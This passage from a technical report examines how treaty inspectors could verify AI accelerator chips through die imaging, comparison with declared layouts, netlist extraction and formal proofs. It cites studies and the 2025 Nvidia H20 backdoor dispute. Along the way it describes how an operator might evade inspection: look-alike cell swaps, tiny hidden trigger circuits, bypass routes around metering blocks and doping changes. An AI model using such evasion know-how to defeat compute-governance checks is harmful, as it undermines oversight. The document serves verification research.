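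Abt and colleagues also describe comparing an extracted netlist with a library of known circuits to produce a ranked list of possible matches. TechInsights' *Easily study circuit hierarchy and analyze layout using CircuitVision™* advertises circuit reports for patent work that let the user move from a block down to its gates and trace signals through the original layout.

This experience is relevant to a treaty, but a patent holder has an easier task than a treaty inspector. One example of the patented circuit may be enough, and the accused company has no reason to build a decoy that looks like it, whereas an operator might build one to satisfy an inspector.

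Even in patent cases, a circuit's presence may not be enough to prove infringement. In *Nazomi Communications, Inc. v. Nokia Corporation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered patents on hardware that runs Java programs. Western Digital and Sling Media sold products with a processor core that contained such a circuit, called Jazelle. Every core of that design had the circuit, but it was "dormant" without a software package that neither company had installed.

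The district court ruled that the products did not infringe, because the patents covered only hardware that could process Java instructions without the user modifying it. The appeals court agreed, according to Justia's *Nazomi Commc'ns, Inc. v. Nokia Corp* (2014). Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit* quotes the appeals court's reasoning that installing the software would be "adding new functionality not currently present". The district court contrasted this with an earlier case in which the infringing product already contained the function, and customers could buy a key to unlock it.

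The ruling depended on the wording of the patents, but the same problem would arise under a treaty. A metering block that needs firmware from the operator could be complete and correctly connected yet never operate. The agreement should specify what the block must do by default. The off-switch handles this well because a block that never starts keeps its part of the chip off.

A block can also be active and correctly connected but badly designed. The random number generator on the ticket chip that Nohl and colleagues examined could produce only 65,535 values and started from the same state whenever the card powered up. By controlling the timing, Nohl and colleagues could make it produce the same number for every query. If the security blocks on an AI chip had this fault, the owner could keep reusing an old licence. Images would still match the declared layout, because the fault is in the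 declared design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that random number generators are difficult to verify and suggests using a stored counter instead in some blocks.

### Routes that avoid the block

The off-switch proposal describes an attack in which the chip's owner rewrites a program to use only parts of the chip that no security block controls. Suppose a compute unit has three data inputs. Two receive data through security blocks, and the third connects to a debugging port on the far side of the die. Traces from the security blocks would reach the compute unit as declared without coming near the port.

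The analyst could instead trace backwards from the compute unit, which would reveal all three inputs. The analyst would then have to establish where the data for each input can come from. If every gate has two inputs, a trace 20 steps back could include about a million gates. Stopping at registers keeps the trace short but doesn't show what can write to those registers. Karadağ and colleagues note that in real designs, feedback often joins control and data circuits into one large group. A signal can travel from any element in such a group to any other, so a backward trace may spread over much of the die.

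Software can do this search on the declared design by removing the security blocks from the netlist and checking whether data can still reach the multipliers. The result applies to the manufactured chip only if the factory added no other route. An undeclared wire could start at any pin, register or memory array and join the data path beyond the last point the analyst traced. The laboratory would have to image the rest of the die to rule out such a wire.

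## Comparing one whole layer with the declared layout

A laboratory can check the rest of a die for changes by imaging a single layer across the whole die and using software to compare each standard cell in the image with the declared layout. Laboratories usually image the lowest layer, which contains the transistors, because extra logic needs extra transistors.

### How the method developed

*On Application of One-class SVM to Reverse Engineering-Based Hardware Trojan Detection* (Bao, Forte and Srivastava, 2014) proposes a way to look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit. The laboratory stops once it has images of every layer, because labelling all the structures and turning the labels into a netlist takes a lot of manual work. Software then divides each image into small squares and measures how much of the declared pattern is missing from each square and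 how much extra there is. It ignores differences within a margin that allows for manufacturing variation and uneven polishing.

This approach can also find wires that the factory made too thin. A netlist would not show this because it records connections, not widths. Bao and colleagues reported high accuracy, but only in simulation, on six public circuits of 50 to just over 100,000 gates.

In *A High Efficiency Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Based on Fast SEM Imaging*, Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues (2015) exposed a single layer of a chip and automatically took several hundred electron microscope images of it. Software could compare these directly with a trusted image of the same design or, if only a design file was available, recognise the standard cells and count each type. Counting would miss two cells that had swapped positions, so later work checked each position.

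In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* (2018), Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues compared a fast, low-quality scan of a smart card chip with a slow, high-quality reference image. They simulated changes to the chip by editing the images. Scanning a die 1.5 millimetres square took six seconds at the coarsest setting and 11 days at the finest, so they looked for a setting just good enough to reveal the changes. An inspector could similarly examine one die thoroughly, then save time on later samples by comparing quick scans of them with the first die's images.

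### From a die to a list of alarms

The fullest public example is the 2023 study by Puschner and colleagues, who milled and etched away the silicon to reach the cells from the back. This avoids stripping a dozen metal layers evenly, but the advantage would disappear for a chip with power wiring on its back. Bare dies are slightly curved, so the laboratory has to adjust the cut as it goes. Vashistha and colleagues used a milling machine that tracks the curvature and can thin the silicon to one or two micrometres.

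The microscope records the layer as a grid of tiles. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip has 4,225 tiles, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. In the public dataset *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, neighbouring tiles overlap by 10 percent, so software can join them by matching the details they share.

Next, the analysts align the joined picture with the design file. An image taken from the back is a mirror image, so they have to flip it and often rotate it. In Puschner and colleagues' work, joining errors also made the pictures slightly trapezoidal, so the team had to correct the perspective as well as the scale. A scale error of only 0.1 percent shifts the far edge of a picture one millimetre wide by a micrometre, more than the height of a cell on a 28-nanometre chip. On a die the size of the H100's, about 28 millimetres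 across, the shift would be 28 micrometres.

The team published its software under the name emsec. According to the instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the analyst corrects the remaining errors by marking the edges of the chip, checking roughly every fifth tile, and noting how far the outlines from the design file are from the visible cells. The software estimates the offsets for the tiles in between and cuts out a small picture of every cell.

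The software then makes two comparisons. Designers fill the gaps in rows of standard cells with filler cells, which have no logic function and almost no contacts to the wiring above, so the software raises an alarm if it finds contacts where the design file lists a filler cell. For ordinary cells, it compares each cell's picture with an example of the declared type and raises an alarm if the two differ too much.

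An analyst reviews each alarm and either dismisses it or saves it for closer study. The software can display the suspect cell with processed versions of the image. The analyst also sets how close a match must be to avoid an alarm. A stricter requirement catches more altered cells but produces more false alarms.

### A test on four chips

Puschner and colleagues needed chips with known changes but did not want to pay a factory to make them. Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed several chips during his doctoral research and still had both the design files and the finished chips. He altered the files and left the chips unchanged. If a file lists a filler cell where the chip has a logic gate, the comparison gives the same result as if a factory had added the gate. The colleagues who searched for the changes did not know where Moos had made them.

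Each file had ten changes at random positions. Four made the chip appear to have an added cell, and six made it appear to have one cell in place of another.

| Chip | Cells, including fillers | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
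| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

Puschner and colleagues missed three of the 40 changes, all of them replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The detection software took two to five hours per chip. Ruhr University Bochum reports 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million standard cells. The table lists 517 in 3.4 million because it also counts filler cells.

The result for added cells is encouraging for inspectors, since a substantial hidden function would normally need extra gates. But a method that misses one added cell in ten could still find all 16 by chance. The misses at 28 nanometres could have come from poor images or from the cells being hard to tell apart, and six replaced cells per chip were too few to determine which.

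Steffen Becker, a co-author, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a better electron microscope would cost millions of dollars. He thought the method was worthwhile only when there was already a concrete suspicion, because it is expensive and destroys the chip. That is reasonable advice for a company buying chips, but governments checking an agreement may want routine inspections. Becker also said that examining a few random chips from a batch could rule out changes with high probability.

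### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in March 2026 to test whether better pictures would have prevented the misses. To separate the effect of image quality from that of cell design, they aligned 50 copies of each cell type and kept only the contacts that appeared in most copies. Dust and noise differ from copy to copy, so this mostly removes them.

They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of contacts that coincide when one cell is laid over the other. In one example, two cells have 16 contacts between them and 12 coincide, so the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the software cannot distinguish the cells by their contacts, even in a perfect image.

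| Chip | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 method | False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 343 | 91 |

Most of the look-alike pairs have opposite functions. Four of the five pairs at 28 nanometres consist of a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. The fifth pair, like the one at 90 nanometres, consists of an XOR gate and its opposite, XNOR. In the pair at 40 nanometres, one cell holds a wire permanently at 1 and the other holds one at 0. The 65-nanometre library has no perfect match, but its closest pair scores 0.97.

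The five pairs at 28 nanometres involve nine cell types. By Dorschel and colleagues' counts, about 9,600 cells on that chip, or 0.7 percent of the total, belong to these types. At the same share, about 6.6 million cells on a billion-cell chip would have an indistinguishable opposite.

Dorschel and colleagues also changed the test for an alarm. The 2023 software flagged a cell that matched its declared type poorly, while theirs flags a cell that matches another type better. Noise usually worsens the match with every type equally, so it should cause fewer false alarms under the new test. The new method found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. False alarms fell at 90 and 28 nanometres and rose at 40 and 65, although the paper's text mentions improvement on three of the four chips. On the 65-nanometre chip, the software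 misidentified bright flaws in the images as contacts. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods, because they fail for different reasons.

The 24 successes are consistent with the finding about look-alikes, because the planted changes were random and random swaps seldom involve such a pair. An operator with something to hide would choose swaps more carefully. To estimate how often a chosen swap would go unnoticed, Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs in each library and compared every copy of one cell with the average of the other. At 28 nanometres, their method missed most swaps within the five indistinguishable pairs and did much better from the sixth pair on. At 90 nanometres, it missed almost none after the first pair. At 65 nanometres, it missed about half the swaps for two of the ten pairs, even though neither pair had a score of 1.

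They conclude that better microscopes would reduce noise but could not solve the problem alone. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front might distinguish some pairs, but would help little with opposites such as XOR and XNOR, whose contacts are in the same places.

For designs that need high assurance, Dorschel and colleagues recommend scoring the cell library for similarity in advance and excluding both cells of any pair that is too similar. At 28 nanometres, this would exclude the nine types, a loss they describe as negligible. A factory could still insert an excluded cell, but that cell would no longer resemble any in the declared layout. They also ask manufacturers to give every cell type its own pattern of contacts.

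An agreement could adopt the same rule for future chips. The inspector should score the library independently, because the operator chooses it and might prefer one with many look-alikes. The inspector can do this without opening a chip if the operator supplies the layouts of the individual cells. For existing chips, the inspector can at least list the cells that have look-alikes and use other methods to check the ones in sensitive places, such as a licence-checking block.

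### False alarms on a chip with a billion cells

At the rate of 500 false alarms in 1.5 million cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. At 30 seconds each, a team of four would need about four months to review them. If the operator had altered ten cells and the software flagged all of them, only one alarm in about 33,000 would be real, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss it.

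Computing time is a smaller problem. Finding the contacts on the 28-nanometre chip took Dorschel and colleagues 20 hours on a laptop. At that speed, a billion cells would need about 14,000 laptop-hours, which 600 such laptops could finish in a day.

The number of alarms depends heavily on the images. With filler cells included, the 2023 method's rate corresponds to about 300,000 alarms per billion cells for the 90-nanometre chip and 11,000 for the 65-nanometre chip. Cleaner samples could therefore save more work than extra reviewers. Ruhr University Bochum recommends preparing chips in a clean room and using microscopes designed for imaging chips.

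Imaging a second die from the same masks would also help, but the published counts are not enough to determine how much. If false alarms fell at random, only about 110 of a billion cells would raise one on both dies, and a reviewer could examine those in an hour. But dust and debris caused only 161 of the 517 false alarms in the 2023 study. If all the others came from features of the design and recurred on every die, more than 200,000 would remain.

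Ignoring alarms on only one die also makes it easier to miss real changes. If the software has a 50 percent chance of flagging an altered cell on each die, it will flag the cell on both only a quarter of the time. The second die is most useful for cells that dust covered on the first die, because the first image contains no evidence about them.

When time is short, reviewers can start with the most suspicious cells. Dorschel and colleagues recommend ranking cells by how much better another type fits than the declared one, then working down the list as far as the budget allows.

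Inspectors could measure their miss rate by using Moos's trick. Before the comparison, a third party would change 100 cells in a copy of the declared layout without telling the analysts where. If the analysts found all 100, they could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about 3 percent of such changes. The planted changes would also give reviewers something real to find among hundreds of thousands of false alarms. Some of the planted changes should involve the most similar cells in the library, or the measured miss rate will be too low.

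### Results on newer chips

None of the four chips is close to the leading edge. The most advanced of them only just meets the draft treaty's definition of an advanced chip. An H100 die is about 850 times as large as the area Puschner and colleagues examined on that chip.

Contamination is also a bigger problem on newer chips. A one-micrometre speck of dust would cover slightly more than one row of cells on a 28-nanometre chip, but more than four rows of the 228-nanometre-tall cells in SMIC's N+3 process. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to be even harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they base this prediction on a single 28-nanometre library, and other manufacturers' cells may differ.

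More recent studies have improved the software but have not tested it on leading-edge chips. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained an image-generating model to turn noisy microscope pictures into clean layouts. They dissolved the upper layers of a microcontroller with hydrofluoric acid and photographed a patch about 156 micrometres square, less than 0.2 percent of the die. The software detected altered shapes with more than 91 percent accuracy. The chip's features are coarse, with cells 700 to 800 nanometres wide and several micrometres long. Models of this kind can also fill in patterns learned in training, so an inspector would want to know how often the software replaces a real change with the usual pattern.

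*Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (Lippmann, 2022) describes RESEC, a project to develop a complete process for verifying chips at 40 nanometres and below. The researchers tried the process on a design with experimental changes. Karadağ and colleagues found in their survey that few published studies cover the fin-shaped transistors in current AI chips. An inspector would therefore have to measure error rates on the actual design before relying on them.

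### What a match proves

If the comparison finds no confirmed mismatch, the inspector can conclude that the lowest layer of this die matches the declared layout file, within the measured error rates. This conclusion also extends to other dies made from the same masks. The inspection record should list the cells that dust or damage hid, the cell types that have a look-alike, and the share of planted changes that the analysts found.

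The operator supplies the declared layout, so a match does not show that the layout is harmless. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design contains no backdoors, which makes sense for a company that drew the layout itself and distrusts only the factory. In a treaty inspection, the comparison at least forces the operator to include any hidden function in the layout file, where analysts can search for it.

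The operator may be reluctant to hand over the full layout. The public dataset shows that the comparison can work with much less, because its files contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label for its type. The inspector could then confirm that all cells with the same label look alike, without learning how they connect. However, the inspector would not learn which type of gate each label stands for. If every cell labeled as an AND gate were actually an OR gate, the cells with that label would still match each other.

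Checking only the lowest layer also leaves the wiring unchecked, so it would not reveal the rerouted TEST wire in the three-gate circuit described earlier. Laboratories can compare the metal layers with the declared layout too. *Verification of Physical Chip Layouts Using GDSII Design Data* (2019) presents an algorithm that recovers the layout from a chip and compares it with the original file. The ViTaL framework (2021) adds a statistical treatment of errors. According to the paper's abstract in ScienceGate's *layout verification*, it produced the first quantitative results for the fine metal layers of a 40-nanometre chip.

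Errors matter more in wiring than in cells. A cell usually has several contacts, so the software can often identify it even if one contact is unclear. The gap between two wires may be only a few pixels wide, and a speck of dust or a polishing error can hide it. *SAMSEM* (2026) describes software for tracing metal wires, developed with images of 14 chips, and says that recovering a netlist tolerates very few mistakes. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (August 2026) still describes accurately separating the structures in chip images as a challenge.

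## Questions that need the complete netlist

Comparing images with the declared layout shows whether a die is the one the operator declared. An agreement may also raise questions about everything the chip can do:

- Does it have a hidden function, such as a circuit that shuts it down on a secret signal?
- Can anything bypass the block that meters its use?
- Does data have an undeclared way out?

An operator who answers no to any of these questions makes an absence claim, a claim that something is nowhere on the chip. If the operator keeps the design secret, the inspector can check such a claim only by recovering the complete netlist and working out what the circuit can do.

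### Why a few regions are not enough

A hidden function can be very small. Suppose an operator wants a chip to stop working when a particular 64-bit number appears in one of its registers. Comparing the register with a fixed number takes 21 four-input AND gates and about 32 inverters, and one more gate can stop the chip. These 54 gates need about 300 transistors, which would cover 3 square micrometres at the H100's average density, or about one part in 270 million of the die. Ordinary testing would almost certainly never set the circuit off, because trying every 64-bit number at a billion a second would take 585 years.

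The circuit can also be almost anywhere, since any gap that holds filler cells is a possible site. Its 54 gates don't have to be next to each other, and if the operator scattered them across the die, an inspector who imaged one would see an ordinary gate.

A gate's function depends on wires that may end millimetres away. For example, an OR gate in front of the multipliers is harmless if its second input comes from a documented power-saving circuit, but it is a bypass if that input comes from an undeclared pin. A close-up image of the gate looks the same in both cases.

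Clean images of a few regions don't prove that the chip has no violations. Random sampling is likely to find a violation that repeats all over the die, but it could miss a single copy of the 54-gate circuit, which is enough to shut the chip down. The case for extracting the complete netlist is weaker for violations that have to be large, such as a second high-speed link, because an overview image would show them.

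### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to settle a claim that a commercial AI chip lacks a particular feature. In July, the US government lifted a block on sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Members of Congress had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require high-end chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling.

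On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. The regulator cited unnamed US experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20 chips sold in China and to submit supporting materials, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). China Daily's *China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025) calls the supporting materials "relevant proof materials". The regulator's statement did not specify what would count as proof.

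Nvidia had reason to take the summons seriously, even though it was neither a penalty nor a formal security review. According to Geopolitechs, the same regulator opened a review of the US memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". It followed with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber. Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. His main example was the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government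 access to users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. The post recommends "rigorous internal testing" and "independent validation", but it includes no design files, test results or outside assessment of the H20. Reber's argument is a reason to doubt that Nvidia would want a backdoor, but it doesn't show what is in the chip, which is what the regulator had asked.

Chinese authorities later told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Security may not have been the authorities' only reason. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism had already grown after US officials publicly described the H20 as outdated and said selling it could slow Huawei's growth.

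Proving the accusation would have been straightforward if it was true, because one demonstration of a remote shutdown would have been enough. To support its denial with comparable evidence, Nvidia would have had to supply much more:

- the complete design files, for experts to search
- H20 chips that the regulator picked at random, for a laboratory to compare with those files
- the source code of the firmware and drivers, and a way to confirm that the chips run it

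Software matters because a remote shutdown may not need a dedicated circuit. The two sides would also have needed to agree on what counts as a backdoor, since an ordinary remote update can disable a chip. Nvidia would have been giving its most valuable designs to a government that supports its competitors.

Chinese buyers could reduce the risk more cheaply by keeping the chips on a network with no outside connection, so that a remote command would have no direct route to them. Isolation would contain many backdoors, although a trigger hidden in a file that a user loads could still get through. It would not reveal whether the chips contain any backdoors.

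### From images to a netlist

Without the design files, the laboratory has to recover the circuit from the silicon. Karadağ and colleagues divide this work into five stages.

1. **Preparation.** The laboratory removes the layers one at a time and has to stop at the right depth each time. It can judge the depth by inspecting the surface under a microscope or by measuring the ultraviolet light that the material gives off under an ion beam.
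2. **Imaging.** For metal layers, laboratories prefer a detector for electrons that bounce back from the sample, because it distinguishes metal from insulation well. For transistor gates, they collect the slower electrons that the beam knocks out of the surface, which reveal fine relief.
3. **Stitching and stacking.** After joining neighbouring images, software adjusts the whole mosaic, because small errors in position accumulate. Next, it warps each layer to fit the one below, so that the vias meet the right wires.
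4. **Tracing shapes.** Software labels the pixels that belong to wires, vias and transistors. Simple methods sort pixels by brightness, and newer ones use neural networks. The software can also flag shapes that the factory's design rules forbid, such as a wire that is too thin.
5. **Extraction.** Software recognises each standard cell from a library of examples, or identifies the transistors inside it and works out their logic function. It then follows the wires and vias from cell to cell and writes out the netlist.

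The third stage requires many images. *Capturing Die Layout of Obsolete ASIC Using Extreme Field of View SEM* describes an attempt to document an old chip so that engineers could recreate it. The die measured 10 by 10 millimetres. Each layer took about 10,000 images at a resolution of about 10 nanometres. At the same rate, a die the size of the H100's would need about 81,000 images per layer, or about 1.2 million for 15 layers.

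The fourth stage is a common source of errors. A model trained on one chip often does poorly on another, because materials, shapes and image brightness vary. Training a model for a new chip usually requires labelled examples, which take people a long time to prepare. Karadağ and colleagues think manual correction will remain unavoidable, but some of the papers they cite for this are from 2018 and 2020, before the latest advances in image recognition.

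### From a netlist to an answer

The recovered netlist is an unlabelled list of up to billions of gates. Analysts first group the gates by their connections, because gates in the same block tend to have more connections to one another than to the rest of the chip, and the bits of one register usually share control signals. They then compare the groups with a library of known circuits, such as adders and ciphers. They also look for the registers that record which step an operation has reached, and reconstruct the order of the steps.

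Most published research stops around this point. Karadağ and colleagues found few attempts to recover a complete algorithm from a netlist. They found only manual analysis by experts for the final task of interpreting the algorithm's purpose.

An inspector doesn't need to understand the whole chip, however, to test one precise statement about it. In the three-gate circuit described earlier, the chip runs when there is a request and either TEST is 1 or the chip is unlocked:

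RUN = REQUEST AND (TEST OR NOT LOCKED)

To check that a locked chip can never run, software sets LOCKED to 1 and searches for inputs that make RUN equal to 1. If the layout holds TEST at 0, the part in brackets is always 0 and no such inputs exist, which proves that the locked chip can never run. If TEST is an outside pin, the software finds a counterexample with TEST and REQUEST both at 1. Programs called satisfiability solvers can do this for much larger circuits without trying every combination of inputs.

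Real chips also have memory, so the statement has to hold for every sequence of inputs. A common method is induction, in which the software proves that the statement is true when the chip powers on, and that if it is true at one clock tick, it is true at the next. The second step often fails at first because the software considers internal states that the chip can never reach. An engineer then has to find and prove extra facts that exclude those states.

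Each of the three treaty questions needs its own formal statement. For the question about a bypass, it might be that the multipliers never run while the metering block's allowance is zero.

To check whether secret data can leak, the software can model two copies of the chip that differ only in the secret data they hold. It then tries to prove that every output not meant to carry that data is identical in both copies at every clock tick. Outputs that are allowed to carry data will differ anyway, so this test cannot rule out a message hidden in permitted traffic.

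A hidden function is harder to express, because a function is hidden only relative to a description of what the chip should do. With an approved description, software can try to prove that the netlist always behaves as described. Chip designers routinely run such equivalence checks on their own work. Without a description, analysts can only look for suspicious features, such as gates whose output never changes in long simulations. Many innocent circuits, including those that handle rare errors, also contain such gates.

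### What laboratories have published

Published work on recovering circuits from chips is far behind the chips that an agreement would cover. Of the 79 such publications in the survey by Karadağ and colleagues, 40 give the process node, and most of those concern nodes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which factories introduced between 1999 and 2010.

Software that turns images of all the layers into a layout file, ready for netlist extraction, has existed since at least 2018. RESEC, the project on chips at 40 nanometres and below, was still at an interim stage in 2022, according to Lippmann. *Multi-Partner Project* (Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues, 2025) reports advances in preparing samples, processing images and analysing netlists.

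The most advanced published result with a complete match covers only part of a chip. In *Preparation, Imaging, and Design Extraction*, Udelhoven, Baur and colleagues (2021) examined a large region of a custom 14-nanometre chip with fin-shaped transistors. They reconstructed the transistors and the contacts just above them, and their reconstruction completely matched the original design file. This is good evidence that a laboratory can recover the smallest features of a fairly modern chip. But the reconstruction leaves out the metal layers above, so it could not yield a netlist of the region. They call it a critical first step towards checking a complete design.

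Researchers in RAVEN, a US government programme, have since removed layers across entire 10-nanometre chips and photographed some of the lowest wiring. Structures that store electric charge wore away more slowly than their surroundings and left residue. In images of one metal layer, brightness varied so much along the wires that conventional software could hardly trace them, although neural networks were more promising.

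The chip that Torrance, James and their colleagues traced twice in full had 12,000 gates, while a large AI chip has billions. Commercial and government laboratories may have extracted much larger netlists without publishing them, but a treaty inspector could not rely on such work without seeing its error rates.

Other laboratories can check very little of the published work. Karadağ and colleagues tried to use all 30 sets of software and data released with the surveyed papers, and could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers, or 4 percent. They point out that a government agency cannot independently verify a contractor's findings if the contractor's tools and data are secret. Rival governments, which have less reason to trust each other's laboratories, would have the same problem.

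Published accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because many measure how well the software labels pixels. If the software mistakenly joins two wires with a bridge of nine pixels in an image of 100 million, more than 99.99999 percent of the pixels are still correct, but two separate signals have become one. Researchers have proposed a better measure that counts only the errors that change an electrical connection, but few use it.

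### How errors add up

Suppose the software gets each element of the circuit wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. An element here is a cell, a stretch of wire or a via. Then:

expected errors = *e* × number of elements

chance that a path of *n* elements is correct = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The table applies these formulas to a path of 100 elements, a security block of 50,000 and a die of 50 billion.

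| Error rate | Path correct | Expected errors in the block | Block correct | Expected errors on the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 500 | practically never | 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 5 | 0.7% | 5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99999% | 0.00005 | 99.995% | 50 |

At an error rate of one in a million, a laboratory will probably recover the block perfectly, but its netlist of the whole die will have 50,000 errors. To have a 95 percent chance of recovering the whole die perfectly, the laboratory would need an error rate of about one in a trillion.

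One person spending 30 seconds on each error could review 50,000 errors in about ten working weeks, but finding them is harder. Software can list the errors that produce impossible circuits, such as a gate with no input. Other errors turn one plausible circuit into another, and without a declared layout, the analyst has nothing to compare the extracted circuit with.

Repeating the extraction on more dies greatly reduces random errors. If the laboratory extracts three dies and accepts whatever at least two of them agree on, an error remains only if at least two dies have it in the same place. At one error in a million per die, the expected number of errors falls from 50,000 to 0.15. At one in 10,000, it falls from 5 million to about 1,500. According to Karadağ and colleagues, perfect results require several samples of the same chip. Extra dies do not help with errors that recur from die to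 die, such as confusion between two cells that look alike.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on how the inspector uses the netlist. At one error per million elements, a hidden route with 100 elements has a 99.99 percent chance of appearing intact, so a search for unwanted routes would very probably find it. False connections would create some routes that don't exist on the chip, but the analyst could rule these out by rechecking the images. A search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that the chip has no unwanted routes, unless the operator knows which mistakes the software makes consistently and designs the hidden circuit to exploit them.

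A formal proof is more sensitive to errors, because it applies to the recovered netlist and a single error in the wrong place can make its conclusion false for the chip. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all the netlist-analysis methods they surveyed assume an error-free netlist. They recommend testing the methods on netlists with realistic mistakes and studying which errors are easier to correct in the netlist than in the images.

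### Whether inspectors could check finished chips

Harack and colleagues write that checking a finished chip "does not appear to be technically feasible" beyond a certain level of miniaturisation and complexity. No known method can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers without destroying the chip. They add that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state could take apart dozens of clean chips and the next one, which it puts into use, could still contain a backdoor.

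Their case is strongest for proving that a particular chip is safe to use. It is weaker for claims about a production run, where destroying a few samples is acceptable. They say it is unclear whether imaging and removing every layer is feasible, and call for research into the practical limits.

They also acknowledge that random inspection can restrict cheating that requires many altered chips. For instance, an operator who wants to exceed a limit on computing power has to alter many chips, and a random sample would probably include some of them. But a single altered chip inside a secure group of AI chips might let an outsider read sensitive data, and sampling offers little protection against that.

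Harack and colleagues see two ways around the problem. In the first, the parties design and build the chips together, so each can watch for hidden additions. Leading designers and manufacturers would resist, because joint production could reveal trade secrets that their governments consider important for economic and military security. A joint verification method that protected those secrets would remove much of the objection, but nobody has developed one for leading-edge chips.

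The other option is to keep leading-edge chips out of the roles that verification depends on. Those roles could go to an older, simpler chip with larger features, which a laboratory can image reliably. For example, all data leaving a group of AI chips could pass through such a chip. The inspector would then have to check the older chip and the wiring around it, and could worry less about what the AI chips contain. Older chips are slower, so this would reduce performance if much data had to pass through them.

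### Reviewing a disclosed design

A third option is disclosure, in which the operator gives inspectors the complete design, experts search it for unwanted functions, and a laboratory then compares sampled dies with the declared layout.

Using the operator's netlist avoids the hardest parts of extraction. The netlist comes from the operator's design files, so it has no imaging errors, and it can include signal names and the division into blocks. Standard design software can confirm that the netlist and the declared layout describe the same circuit. Proofs about the netlist then apply to the layout, and the laboratory only has to establish that the chip matches the layout.

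Errors also do less damage in a comparison, where dust that hides a via causes one alarm at a known position. During extraction, the same dust may cause the software to join the wrong wires and misread everything connected to them.

The repetition in AI chips makes formal proofs more practical. If the 144 compute units of an H100 have identical netlists, software can prove a statement about one unit and apply it to the other 143, though it has to check the connections between units separately. Recent research has also shortened some proofs about arithmetic circuits. After design software optimises a multiplier, its adders are hard to recognise. Karadağ and colleagues list a 2025 method that rewrites the circuit into equivalent forms until the adders reappear, which makes it easier to prove that the multiplier is correct.

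The laboratory still has to image every layer of the whole die to check an absence claim. The operator also has to trust the inspectors with its design, as Nvidia would have had to in the H20 dispute.

Reviewers can miss weaknesses in a design even when they have the complete netlist. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in 2018, let attackers work out secret data from the timing of ordinary operations. The companies that made the processors had the complete netlists but overlooked the flaws for years. A proof covers only the statements somebody thought to test, and an operator could deliberately include a kind of weakness that reviewers don't expect.

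### What a perfect netlist leaves out

Even a netlist without errors doesn't fully describe a chip. Changing the impurities (doping) in a few transistors can fix a gate's output at 0 or 1 without altering the shapes in an ordinary image, so the recovered netlist would still list a working gate. In a random number generator, a change like this could make the numbers predictable to someone who knew about it, even though they still looked random in tests.

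A netlist also treats signals as zeros and ones, although voltages in real circuits change gradually. An operator could add a small capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. After thousands of switches in quick succession, its voltage would be high enough to trigger a hidden function. An analyst who looked only at the logic might mistake the capacitor for one of the many that steady a chip's power supply. Botero and colleagues describe a similar problem on circuit boards, where slightly changing a wire's electrical properties can cause unwanted behaviour under certain conditions, with no visible difference in structure.

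The netlist also omits firmware and fuse settings. It shows that a chip can load new instructions, but not which ones it will later receive. If firmware can turn off the metering block, a proof about the circuit depends on an assumption about the firmware that the inspector has to verify separately.

The netlist describes only the dies that the laboratory took apart, and other dies may differ in their doping, their fuses or even their masks.

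Finally, the violation may be outside the die. Botero and colleagues mention an October 2018 press report alleging that someone had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the US company Supermicro. Supermicro and its customers Apple and Amazon denied the report. Even a perfect netlist of the server's main processor would not include such a chip.

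## How much of the layout must be imaged

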